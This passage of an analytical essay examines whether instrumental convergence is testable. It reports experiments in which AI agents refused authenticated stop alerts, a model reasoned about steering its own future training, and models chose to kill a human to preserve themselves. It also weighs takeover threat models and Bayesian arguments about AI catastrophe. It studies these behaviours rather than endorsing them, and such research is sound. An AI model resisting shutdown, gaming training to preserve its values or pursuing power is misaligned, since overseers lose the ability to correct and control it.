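Agents refused to stop much more often than they sought power. During some jobs, the experimenters sent a security alert, with the correct code, telling the agent to abandon its work. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts. The models' stated reason was that the alert might be forged. It arrived as an ordinary user message, and Claude argued that someone could have copied the code from the original instructions. Bostrom's list includes keeping one's final goals unchanged, but refusing an order because it might be forged is not an example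 of that, just as a person who hangs up on a caller claiming to be from their bank is not protecting their final goals. Unless the stated reasons were a cover for something else, the agents were being loyal to the people they took to be in charge, which is closer to obedience than to instrumental reasoning.

### Following a model through training

If instrumental goals come from learning to pursue objectives well, they should become more common as training improves that ability. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* tests this idea on the smaller, seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3 using InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 written scenarios on themes such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying and deception. Another language model judges whether each reply contains instrumentally convergent reasoning.

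The judge found such reasoning in 25.0% of replies after OLMo-3 had learned to imitate worked examples, and in 38.2% after further training on which of two answers people prefer. During the final stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers such as mathematics, the figure rose to 46.1% after 200 steps and then fell to 11.8% in the finished model. A larger version of OLMo-3 also ended with a lower figure, 22.4%, than it had after the worked examples, 35.5%.

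So training a model harder on an objective doesn't always produce more talk of this kind. The exact figures are less reliable. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of replies at the peak, though on 88% for the finished model. The researchers also cut off every reply at 1,024, presumably tokens, the word fragments that models write in. If the later versions reasoned longer, more of their replies would have ended before reaching a plan, which alone could lower the score.

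Even perfect scoring wouldn't show why OLMo-3 replied as it did. Its replies didn't win it any resources or keep it running, and the benchmark doesn't compare cases where a resource is useful with cases where it isn't. The scores are best understood as measuring how the model writes about such scenes, so the most natural explanation is imitation of its training text, modified by later training.

Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, describe behaviour that looks much more like instrumental reasoning. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In records of routine evaluations, they found that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, unprompted, that developers might use its actions to train future models. It sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and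 factored this into its decision. The scenarios did not mention training, so obedience is an unlikely explanation.

This is a small example of Bostrom's point about goals, since a model that wants certain values to last has a reason to act in ways that training will reinforce. The goals GLM-5.3 was protecting seemed to be ones it believed its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could protect bad goals. The origin of this reasoning is less certain. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it grew out of a habit of thinking about how to get a high reward, which the model acquired in reinforcement learning. If so, the model may have started thinking about training because doing so increased its reward, and only later applied the habit to preserving its values.

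All these experiments lack agents with different final goals, and training is also the best way to supply them. Translating a novel and counting birds are different tasks, but an agent may do both because its single final goal is to do what the user asks. If such an agent takes a second computer for each task, that shows the computer is useful for many tasks, but not that agents with different final goals would all take it. Researchers could instead train copies of one model to care about different things even without instructions, such as accurate translations for one copy and protecting birds for another. They could then offer each copy the same resource, sometimes in a form that was no use to it. If the copies took the resource only when it served their own goals, that would be much better evidence for the pursuit thesis than any result so far. If most of them ignored it even when it was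 useful and nothing in their goals or instructions counted against taking it, that would be evidence against the pursuit thesis, though the weak thesis could still be true.

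## The charge that the thesis cannot be falsified

An experiment of that kind could count against the pursuit thesis, so at least one version of instrumental convergence is open to evidence. Critics of the wider case for AI catastrophe often complain that its defenders accept no evidence against it. A prominent example is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025), which criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the matter because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. They open by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world.

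### The complaint and its target

Barnett and colleagues find two main claims in the book. One is that training methods like today's will give AI systems alien preferences, very different from human ones. The other is that once such systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The complaint, put in order, goes like this:

1. Nobody can observe a superintelligent AI yet, so a prediction about one is credible only if it follows from a theory with evidence behind it.
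2. To get that evidence, the theory has to make testable predictions about earlier systems.
3. Yudkowsky and Soares make no such predictions. They offer parables, an analogy with evolution and some examples of misbehaving chatbots.
4. When new evidence seems to go against them, they reply that their theory was compatible with it all along.
5. So the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable".

Barnett and colleagues also write that the theory would most naturally predict that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. This fits badly with step 3. If the theory predicts such plots and there are none, the evidence counts against the theory, so it is falsifiable. Perhaps they mean that the theory makes the prediction and its defenders disown it afterwards. That would be a complaint about the defenders, and we could check it by looking at what they said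 in advance.

Some defenders of the thesis did state a condition in advance. According to Arbital, an AI won't automatically see extra computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it tends to achieve more of its goals with more resources. The entry adds that machine-learning systems did not seem to be at that level as of 2016. So a defender could consistently say that the harmless programs of 2016 were no evidence against the thesis. That defence is harder to use now, because any leading language model can explain why a program benefits from more computing power. Anyone who used it in 2016 should expect to see some instrumental behaviour today, at least from systems with goals of their own.

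Barnett and colleagues never mention instrumental convergence by name, and most of their essay is about final goals. For example, they argue that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, controls the network much more finely than evolution controls a brain, so developers get roughly the motives they train for. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed this. One pointed out that developers control the network through a scoring and updating rule simple enough to fit easily into DNA. The weak thesis holds either way, because an agent with exactly the goals its developers intended could still achieve more of them with more money.

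The second claim, about side effects, does depend on instrumental convergence. It needs both the pursuit thesis and the strong thesis, because an AI with alien preferences is no threat if it never tries to take anything that people need. Some of Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence is relevant here too. For example, in a scenario made up by the AI company Anthropic, several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is distinctly human. That is a reasonable reply to a claim about alien preferences, but it doesn't count against the pursuit thesis, because people also protect themselves partly for the sake of other things they want to do. At most, their answer suggests that the models were imitating people.

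Barnett and colleagues come closest to attacking the thesis itself when they discuss "most possible goals". Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that many different goals could lead an AI to enjoy acting nice, and that most of these would have terrible results if the AI pursued them hard enough. Barnett and colleagues compare this to a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. One could say that most possible goals related to sharing cookies are not generous, but nobody concludes that the cookies are poisoned. Barnett and colleagues are right that counting possible motives doesn't tell us how likely each one is. But we trust coworkers because we have long experience of people, including people who could have got away with harming us. We have no such experience of machines that are more capable than we are, so the comparison weakens the case for confident pessimism more than it supports confident optimism.

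Another reader on the forum replied that it is silly to object that there is no data, because many arguments about AI risk are logical, not empirical, and the relevant behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. This defends the weak thesis well, at least in its mathematical versions, because we can check Tarsney's proofs without a superintelligence. But it is a poor defence of the pursuit thesis, which depends on premises about what AI systems will want, and those premises need evidence.

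A third reader called alien preferences a red herring, because a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous just by having preferences that other people don't share. Someone else replied that alien preferences are essential to the argument Yudkowsky and Soares give. Both seem right. An argument from instrumental convergence requires goals that the agent could serve by taking what others depend on, and many human goals are like that.

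S.K., a commenter who answered the essay point by point, gave the most direct reply to the observation that AI systems aren't plotting against us. S.K. argued that no known model could survive without people or take over from them, so a model would gain nothing by destroying humanity and, if it knew this, would be unlikely to try. This explains well why there have been no serious takeover attempts. But it doesn't cover smaller things that models can already do, such as disabling a shutdown script or taking another team's credits, and evidence about those can count for or against the thesis.

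### Takeovers by mistake

An argument that has circulated on internet forums uses the weakness of present models as evidence against the thesis. If the thesis described these models, they would do whatever they believed would serve their goals. Taking over the world would serve most of the goals people give them. Since they make many mistakes, they should sometimes wrongly conclude that they could take over the world, and try. They don't, so the thesis does not describe them.

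The argument has no force against the weak thesis, which doesn't predict what any agent will do. Its target is the strong thesis, as applied to present language models, and it needs at least four further assumptions:

- The model has a goal that a takeover would serve, and no weightier goal, such as obeying its user, that counts against one.
- It thinks of the option.
- It overestimates its chances enough to make an attempt seem worthwhile.
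- People notice the attempt and recognise it for what it is.

The third is more demanding than it looks. Suppose that carrying on as usual is worth 0.6 to a model, a successful takeover is worth 1 and a failed one is worth 0. The model should attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. The true chance is close to zero, and ordinary mistakes are not that large. A model that often makes ordinary mistakes will still hardly ever misjudge its chances by so much.

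The number of opportunities helps the argument, though. Suppose models have a million conversations a day, consider a takeover in one in every thousand, and wildly overestimate their chances in one in every thousand of those. There would be one attempt a day. If there are no attempts, at least one of these rates must be much lower, or something else must be stopping the models.

People who make the argument think that present models hardly ever consider takeover, because training has made them very good at playing a helpful assistant. An office worker doesn't plan to conquer the world either, and the reason may be the role more than doubts about success. Proponents add that if models were considering takeovers and rejecting them as unrealistic, researchers who study the models' reasoning ought to find signs of it. This half of the argument is better because it doesn't require any large mistakes.

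A common answer is that present models are worse than people at steering the world towards any particular outcome, and that even people seldom try very hard to gain power. That may well explain why no model has tried to gain power. But defenders of the thesis also need to explain why more data and computing power would change this, and how much would be needed. Otherwise, they could give the same explanation for any model that behaves well.

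In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence would want to prevent people from creating a rival, and that this deadline might push a young AI to act too early. If so, we should expect some failed attempts before a successful one. But they also expect the AI to hide its activities until nobody can stop it, in which case we would see nothing.

A theory that allows for both possibilities is still testable if it gives them probabilities. Suppose you give the theory a 50% chance of being true. You think a failed attempt had a 20% chance of coming to light by now if the theory is true, and no chance if it is false. Having seen no failed attempt, you should lower your confidence in the theory to about 44%. If you had put the chance of seeing one at 90% instead of 20%, your confidence should fall to about 9%. So the absence of failed attempts must count against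 the theory at least slightly, if a failed attempt would have counted in its favour. It is hard to say how much, because defenders seldom wrote down the probability beforehand.

### What could count against each version

If power is useful by definition, as in Gallow's example, no observation can refute the claim that power is useful. But whether *money* is power in this sense is an empirical question, and the answer is no for a lottery winner who loses his friends because of the prize. The table applies this distinction between definitional and empirical claims to the main versions of the thesis.

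| Version | What would count against it | What people might wrongly take to count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Power, defined as a costless ability to pursue one's ends, is useful | Nothing | A rich man whose money makes him miserable |
| Money helps with most goals | For most goals in a representative sample, people who receive money do no better than people who don't | Someone turns down a better-paid job |
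| Computing power helps with most goals | Agents with ten times as much do no better on most of a varied set of tasks | An agent never asks for more |
| Survival helps with most goals | Agents that operators switch off halfway see their goals achieved as often as agents that keep running | A chess engine lets people switch it off |
| A larger option set is never worse for an agent that maximises expected utility | An error in the proof. A resource that removes options would count only against applying the theorem to that resource. | An agent refuses a free option, which shows that it doesn't maximise expected utility |
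| Pursuit thesis | Capable agents with many different final goals usually leave useful resources alone | An agent ignores a resource that is no use to it |
| Strong thesis | Agents that could disempower humanity, and know it, generally leave people in control | Models that would certainly fail don't try |

Most of the mistakes in the last column come from treating what an agent does as evidence of what would help it. For example, a chess engine may lose a game because it was switched off, even if it doesn't resist being switched off.

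Nobody should want to test the strong thesis directly. People could learn that it is false by building agents able to disempower them and being left alone, but if it is true they would find out too late. Engineers face a similar problem with bridges. The decisive test of whether a bridge will hold a full train is to drive one across, so they test steel samples and small models first. Researchers could similarly give AI agents a simulated company and see whether they permanently lock out the managers. But leading models can probably detect tests, a problem S.K. raises for alignment testing generally, so an agent that leaves simulated managers in charge may not do the same with real ones.

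Calculation can also refute some versions. Arbital and Sharadin both hold that a strategy must do more than beat doing nothing for agents to converge on it. So anyone who finds an alternative that serves most goals better has a good case against convergence on the original strategy. Arbital uses this test to deny that agents would converge on obeying property law, since a paperclip maker with no rivals could make more paperclips by ignoring the law. Critics can use the same test against claims that agents would converge on seizing resources, if they can find cases where trading would bring in more.

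### When a hedge empties a claim

Defenders can meet almost any of these observations with a hedge. Omohundro's drives are present "unless explicitly counteracted", Bostrom's values serve "a wide range" of goals, and many writers add "other things equal". Philosophers of science call generalisations with such qualifications *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes the dilemma they create. "Birds can fly" is false if it means all birds, since penguins and birds with broken wings can't. "Birds can fly if nothing interferes" seems true, but if "interferes" covers anything that stops a bird from flying, every bird that can't fly counts as an exception and the claim is trivial.

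Whether a hedge is harmless depends on its type. A *comparative* hedge means that everything else is kept the same, as in "other things equal, a driver who has drunk more is more likely to crash." We can test such a claim without knowing what all the other things are. Researchers divide a large group at random, change one factor for one half, and compare the results, since chance will spread the remaining factors about evenly between the halves.

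"Other things equal, more computing power helps" is a claim of this type, and one could test it on AI agents in this way. The encyclopedia's warnings about such experiments would also apply. A new teaching method may do better than an old one only because its novelty motivates the teachers. Similarly, an agent with a larger computing budget may try harder only because it takes the budget as a sign that the task is difficult. Such an experiment also strongly supports the claim only for the population that the researchers sampled, so success on office tasks would not settle whether computing power helps with most goals.

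The comparative hedge therefore leaves the weak thesis with plenty of content. It helps the pursuit thesis less, because the "other things" include the effort, the risk and any rules the agent would break to get a resource, and these are hardly ever equal when it has to act.

"Unless explicitly counteracted" is an *exclusive* hedge, which requires certain disturbing factors to be absent. The encyclopedia's example is that planets have elliptical orbits, provided that no significant force except the sun's gravity acts on them. A hedge like this is safe when it specifies the factors in advance. Omohundro's would be safe if, for instance, he counted only an explicit penalty for acquiring resources as counteraction. It becomes empty if the only evidence that someone has counteracted a drive is that the drive is missing.

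Suppose a company trains a model to be helpful and honest, and the model never tries to acquire anything it doesn't need. If such training doesn't count as explicit counteraction, the model is evidence against Omohundro's claim. If it does count, the claim stands but no longer applies to the model, or to most of the AI systems that companies sell. The hedged claim would still have content in that case, because it would cover systems that developers might build if they stopped taking such precautions, or if the precautions failed.

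The philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey have suggested a way to stop open-ended hedges from excusing every exception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that anyone who asserts a hedged law promises to explain each exception by citing some interfering factor, and that the explanation must have support apart from the exception itself. Suppose an agent passes up a useful shortcut, and a defender of the law says that a company rule held it back. The defender can support this by removing the rule and showing that similar agents then take the shortcut. If they still don't, the defender needs a different explanation, and each new one that fails the same sort of test makes the law less credible.

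"A wide range" is vague about quantity, but a threshold would make it precise. Arbital suggests considering all the programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple programming language that could serve as workable utility functions, and calling a strategy convergent if it contains the best findable policy for at least 90% of them. If someone drew 100 of these utility functions at random and found that the strategy contained the best findable policy for only 60, the claim that it is convergent would almost certainly be false.

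This is more definite than "a wide range", but nobody has done the count, and the entry relies on an intuitive judgment of whether the figure is at least 90%. The choice of programs also matters. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so before any filtering about half of them have the full 1,000 bits, roughly the length of a 125-character sentence. Shorter goals, such as making paperclips, would barely affect the total.

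A hedge can also change which claim someone is making. According to Arbital, a claim of instrumental convergence is about a logical property of the space of possible agents, not a prediction about what will happen in any particular laboratory. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the concept allows "relatively easy calls about what ASIs [artificial superintelligences] will do in practice". Laboratory results have little bearing on the first claim but could be evidence against the second. Barnett and colleagues are right to complain if a defender makes the second claim and falls back on the first when the evidence looks bad. A critic who uses the good behaviour of chatbots to refute the first claim is also mistaken.

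### The comparison with survival of the fittest

Biologists have faced a similar charge. If "the fittest" just means those that survive and reproduce, then "survival of the fittest" means only that the survivors survive. Karl Popper, who made falsifiability famous as the mark of science, once thought that natural selection was close to a tautology. He still valued it as a "metaphysical research programme", because it raised detailed problems in many fields and indicated what an acceptable solution would look like. He withdrew his view about the theory's testability and logical status in a lecture published in 1978, which *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin's theory of evolution* (Matt, 2010) excerpts at length. He now held that one can formulate the theory so that it is far from tautological, but that it then has exceptions, since not every feature that evolves is useful. Similarly,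 the weak thesis that "resources help" becomes testable when we name a particular resource, and it then has exceptions too.

In 1979, the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty gave a different answer. They defined fitness as a *propensity*, roughly the number of offspring an organism can be expected to have given its traits and environment. If lightning kills one of two identical twins and the other has children, the twins were still equally fit. So the fitter organism doesn't always leave more offspring, and "the fitter tend to leave more" can explain something. "Helps" works similarly when it means raising the chance of success. An agent with more money can still fail, and its failure doesn't show that the money didn't help.

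The philosopher Elliott Sober accepts that some principles of natural selection are a priori, but denies that this makes them useless. *Causal, A Priori True, and Explanatory* (Elgin and Sober 2014) defends one of his examples, that if one heritable trait is fitter than another, this would causally promote its becoming more common. Marc Lange and Alexander Rosenberg had objected that such truths are only "minimally causal", and that explanations built on them are not causal explanations. They compared these to the explanation of why a mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. They granted that having these numbers of children and strawberries would promote her failure, but held that the explanation isn't causal, because it works by showing that she could not have succeeded.

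Elgin and Sober reply that the principle names a property that makes a difference, unlike the statement that the causes of sleep cause sleep. They also give an example that is harder to dismiss as trivial, R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio. Suppose a generation has 20 males and 80 females, who produce 100 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average 5 offspring each and the females 1.25. Parents who had sons will therefore tend to have more grandchildren, and if a tendency to have sons is heritable, it will spread until the sexes are about equal. The reasoning is a priori, but it helps explain why so many species have roughly as many males as females. The theorems about option sets could be useful in the same way if someone shows that real agents and resources fit them.

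The analogy with biology breaks down because nobody can examine a population of superintelligent agents to find out which goals are common, so "most goals" depends on an assumed distribution. Biologists can count the males and females in a population, or measure how a trait affects survival and then check whether it spreads.

The other difference matters more. A fitter trait spreads without any organism understanding why it is useful, because the organisms that have it leave more offspring. An agent, by contrast, pursues a useful resource only if it notices that the resource would help, thinks it worth the trouble, and has no weightier reason to leave it alone. Selection could partly replace this reasoning if AI systems that gathered resources made more copies of themselves than systems that didn't. But that argument would be about which systems multiply, and it would need evidence about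 how AI systems copy themselves and compete.

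## What a near-certain premise adds to a forecast about AI

Hardly anyone who argues about AI doubts that money and computing power would help with a wide range of goals. LeCun objected that this has little bearing on what real machines will do. We can quantify his objection with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after learning something.

Let D be the claim that AI systems will one day disempower humanity, and let W be the weak thesis. Then

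P(D | W) = P(W | D) × P(D) / [P(W | D) × P(D) + P(W | not D) × P(not D)].

Suppose you initially give D a probability of 10%. If D is true, resources are presumably useful to AI systems, so let P(W | D) be 1. But resources would very probably be useful to harmless systems too, so let P(W | not D) be 0.98. Learning W then raises your probability of D to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.882), or about 10.2%.

An experiment could change the forecast much more. Suppose researchers find that capable agents with many different final goals regularly break rules to get resources, and that this result is five times as likely if D is true as if D is false. Your probability for D should then rise from 10% to about 36%.

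| What you learn | Its probability if D is true | Its probability if D is false | D, starting from 10% | D, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem about option sets | 1 | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| The weak thesis | 1 | 0.98 | 10.2% | 50.5% |
| The experimental result | 0.5 | 0.1 | 35.7% | 83.3% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that learning something you were already nearly sure of can change your other probabilities only slightly. In this example you were already 98.2% sure of W, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.982. Learning W rules out the other 1.8% and divides the probability of each remaining possibility by 0.982, so it could raise D from 10% to at most 10.2%, however closely the two were connected.

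So nobody can consistently treat the weak thesis as too obvious to doubt and also as strong new evidence that AI is dangerous. Many people who expect a disaster don't rest their case on the thesis alone. Bensinger writes in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* that people actually expect one because of a probabilistic update on many lines of evidence, rather than a crisp deduction. Three independent findings, each twice as likely if D is true as if it is false, would raise the probability of D from 10% to 47.1%, and adding W would raise it to 47.6%.

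### Why a forecast may still need the premise

A premise can be necessary for a conclusion without being evidence for it. A kitchen can't catch fire without oxygen, but learning that your kitchen contains oxygen shouldn't make you more worried about a fire. W has the same role in the example above. Since P(W | D) is 1, D can be true only if W is, and discovering that W is false would lower your probability of D from 10% to zero.

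Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the idea a similar place. Incentives to seek power belong to the background picture with which he begins, and he then argues from six premises. In Thorstad's wording, with a deadline of 2070, they are roughly these:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to do so.
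3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will scale up to the full disempowerment of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad points out that the usefulness of power supports two of them. People defend the third by saying it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable, and the fourth by saying power is valuable to agents with many goals.

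If each of the six premises has a probability of 70% given the ones before it, the probability that all six are true is about 12%. If power turned out to be useful for hardly any goals, the third and fourth premises might fall to 10% each, and the overall probability would fall to about 0.2%. But if someone is already 98% sure that power is widely useful, becoming surer would raise the 12% only slightly. Further research on how hard alignment is, or on whether misaligned agents do seek power, could change the overall probability a great deal.

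### Learning what one could have worked out

Bayes' rule, in its usual form, describes someone who has already worked out everything that follows from what they know, so no proof or thought experiment could teach them anything new. This assumption leads to what philosophers of science call the *problem of old evidence*. In 1915, Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had discovered more than half a century earlier. Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayes' rule seems unable to account for this argument. If everyone is already certain of the oddity, it has a probability of 1 whether or not the theory is true, so it can't make the theory more probable.

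The best-known answer is from Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983). Einstein already knew about the orbit, but he learned that his theory implied it, and he could have been unsure of that even though it was a matter of mathematics. Garber gives an example in which a scientist is certain of the old evidence and assigns a probability of 40% to a theory, 40% to "the theory implies the evidence", and 30% to both being true. When she works out that the theory does imply the evidence, her probability for the theory should rise to 0.3/0.4, or 75%.

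The weak thesis can be informative in the same way. Imagine a reader who is convinced by LeCun and Zador's article, which overlooked self-protection as a means to other goals. She is 90% sure that AI systems with harmless goals are harmless agents. She thinks D is impossible if that assumption is true and has a probability of 20% if it is false, so her overall probability for D is 0.1 × 20%, or 2%. Then she hears about the coffee robot. She already knew that robots will run errands and that a robot can't run errands while it is off, but she had never connected the two facts. She gives up her assumption, and her probability for D rises to 20%.

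That is a tenfold increase, and it came only from thinking through things she already knew. But the 20% was her own estimate of how dangerous AI would be if harmless goals were no protection. It must rest on her views about training, human oversight and so on, and the coffee robot gives her no reason to raise it further. She can also make this revision only once. If she then hears about the chess robot and reads Tarsney's proofs, she should not count them as two more reasons of the same size. Garber makes the related point that scientists who designed a theory to account for a known fact should not become more confident in it when they discover that it does. Likewise, people who began to worry about AI because of Omohundro's argument have already taken it into account.

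Philosophers still disagree about how to model this kind of learning. Colin Howson argues that approaches like Garber's cannot solve the problem and that ordinary Bayesian methods can. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* criticises two newer versions of Garber's idea as unsound or under-motivated. Fleisher (2021), in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, instead proposes that a person's beliefs can be divided into fragments, so that someone can know a thing without connecting it to the question at hand. That describes the reader of LeCun and Zador's article well.

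### Dangerous plans and dangerous planners

Some people think convergence supports a much stronger forecast, because it doesn't depend on what AI systems want. In a group discussion, Zack Davis called instrumental convergence "a fact about reality (about the space of possible plans), not AI psychology". Bensinger had made the case at more length in 2023, in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve something extraordinarily difficult, such as building software that runs a human brain at high speed. Bensinger thinks carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

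He gives three reasons. First, a plan that succeeds at something so hard would usually involve gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. Second, such a plan would be more likely to succeed if it included gathering resources and removing threats. Third, people are both a resource and a threat, since we are made of usable matter, depend on land and sunlight that the plan could use, and might build a rival AI. He concludes that the danger is "in the task itself".

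Turner replied in January 2026 that Bensinger had changed the subject. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that most *goals* give an agent reason to do similar things. Bensinger instead claims that most successful *plans* for one hard goal are dangerous, which Turner calls *success-conditioned convergence*. A car illustrates the first idea, because it would help people with many different goals, from visiting a grandmother to starting a bakery. The second is more like the fact that almost every way of getting from London to New York by tonight involves an aircraft, which doesn't show that aircraft are useful for most other goals.

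Turner argues that neither kind of convergence supports a forecast without assumptions about how an AI chooses what to do. Suppose the plan most likely to complete some task has a 90% chance of success and involves seizing a power station, while the best safe plan has a 70% chance. The world determines this difference of 20 percentage points, which Turner calls the *alignment tax*, but which plan the AI chooses depends on the AI. One that cares only about success will seize the power station, while one that refuses to harm people will accept the lower chance. If no safe plan could succeed, trying to succeed would be dangerous whoever did it, but Turner says that Bensinger and Davis don't claim this.

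He adds that "most plans", like "most goals", means nothing without a way of weighting them. Weighting plans by length assumes something about which plans an AI is likely to choose, and a system that hates lying would choose different plans from one that hates people.

Bensinger's post does contain the assumption Turner asks for, though as a separate point. He writes that current methods are on track to produce systems more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. This claim is about AI systems, so evidence about how they plan can count for or against it. Turner also allows that it is reasonable to conjecture that training an AI hard for success will by default make it choose dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them.

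### When counting possibilities predicts what happens

One reader of Turner's article defended Bensinger with an analogy from physics. Two equal containers of gas are connected by an open sliding door. If you close the door, you will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on the left. The obvious explanation is that very few arrangements have so many particles on one side, and it is a good explanation even though you could, in principle, have installed a device that tracks each particle and opens and shuts the door to let particles through in only one direction. So it isn't enough for Turner to say that an AI *could* choose one of the rare safe plans. The reader claimed only that Turner hadn't shown that AI is unlike the gas.

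That seems right, and counting works for the gas for two reasons. First, the majority is enormous. With 100 particles, there is about a 14% chance that more than 55% are on the left, but with 10,000 the chance is about one in 10²³, and a real container holds vastly more. Second, the way you close the door doesn't depend on where the particles are. The second condition is essential. Nobody should predict that tomorrow's newspaper will be gibberish, because its writers choose their letters to make sense, even though nearly all strings of a hundred letters are gibberish, by a far larger majority than 10²³ to one.

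Developers try to make AI systems choose safe plans, so AI is somewhere between the gas and the newspaper. Suppose 1,000 plans would complete a task and 990 of them are dangerous. An AI that picks one at random picks a dangerous plan 99% of the time. If it first throws out 95% of the dangerous plans and none of the safe ones, about 50 dangerous plans and ten safe ones remain, so a random pick is still dangerous 83% of the time. If it throws out 99.9% of the dangerous plans, the figure falls to 9%. The number of dangerous plans matters a great deal here because it determines how reliably the AI has to reject them. It would matter much less for an AI that never draws up most of the dangerous plans, perhaps because it learned to plan from human engineers.

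Counting also requires a way of dividing up the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a square whose sides are between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that the sides are shorter than 2 centimetres is 1/3. But the square's area is between 1 and 16 square centimetres, and if all areas are equally likely, the chance that the area is below 4, which is the same condition, is only 1/5. Someone who knows nothing else about the square has no reason to prefer either answer. Physicists know how to count arrangements of a gas because predictions based on their counts have repeatedly been correct. Nobody has a comparable record for the plans of superintelligent machines, and the count depends on choices like the one that turned a single off state into ten dreams.

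Belrose and Pope's example of adding numbers suggests that training heavily favours some networks over others. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* wrote more specifically that training picks from the *simple* networks that do well on the training data. This is reassuring only if a simple network that does well in training is likely to choose safe plans, and we can't find that out by counting.

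A similar dispute arose over who has the burden of proof. One side compared the goals of a future AI to the surface of a distant planet. If you draw a map of that planet, you can be confident the map is wrong, because so many others are possible. They argued that people who expect AI to be fine by default should likewise have to show why. The other side answered that nobody understands goals well enough to say that all but a tiny region of them would lead to disaster. The reasoning works for the planet because nobody shaped it to match the map, but developers do try to shape an AI's goals, so the comparison also needs evidence that they will mostly fail.

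### Nothing from nothing

Under the heading "Nothing from nothing", Thorstad discusses how many substantive assumptions the case for catastrophe needs. He notes that Bostrom, Carlsmith, and Turner and colleagues have seemed to need very few. He thinks Gallow's results and his own objections to the power-seeking theorems show that the case needs more assumptions about how AI systems work, how well they learn, and how they are trained. This fits the Bayesian calculation. A theorem is true whether AI systems turn out friendly or hostile, so it can't help us predict which they will be until we add something that could differ between the two cases.

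One candidate is that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning they will have goals people don't want them to have. Thorstad replies that this is too weak. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't threaten anyone. An argument for catastrophe needs a system that places far too little weight on the harm of disempowering humanity, or one whose other goals can easily outweigh that harm.

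Whether training will produce such systems is an empirical question. Russell imagined a machine that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, an older language model, and asked whether it would consider doing this. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. That is decent evidence that a language model doesn't need its instructions spelled out the way Russell's machine did. It is weaker evidence of how a model will act, because a system can give the right answer in conversation and still do something else when a shortcut is available, as some of the agents in *Instrumental Choices* did.

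### Amodei and the single-minded machine

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar criticism in a 20,000-word essay published on 26 January 2026. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei knows AI systems well because Anthropic builds some of the most capable ones, but he also has a commercial interest in people believing that companies can build them safely.

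In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei rejects two opposite views. One is that AI systems will never do anything dangerous unprompted, because a machine trained to follow instructions has no more source of such impulses than a robot vacuum cleaner does. The coffee robot example is one answer to this view. Amodei's answer is that AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail, cheating and other behaviour that nobody asked for.

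The other view is that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. As Amodei describes the argument, developers train a model on many kinds of task, and gaining power helps with all of them, so the model learns a general tendency to seek power and applies it to the real world. This goes well beyond the weak thesis because it includes a prediction about what models will learn in training. He calls it a vague conceptual argument that "masks many hidden assumptions", and says that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often such neat stories turn out wrong.

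He most criticises the assumption that a model must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says Anthropic's research has found something much messier. Models first learn from a huge amount of human writing, which gives them a range of humanlike characters, or personas. Researchers believe that later training mostly selects among these personas instead of giving the model a completely new goal. It can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model need not work out the best means itself.

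Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls this a straw man and quotes a reply from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky says that writers talk about a machine that wants only paperclips because it is easier to explain. He says the number of goals "bears zero relevance to anything", since a machine that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would behave the same way.

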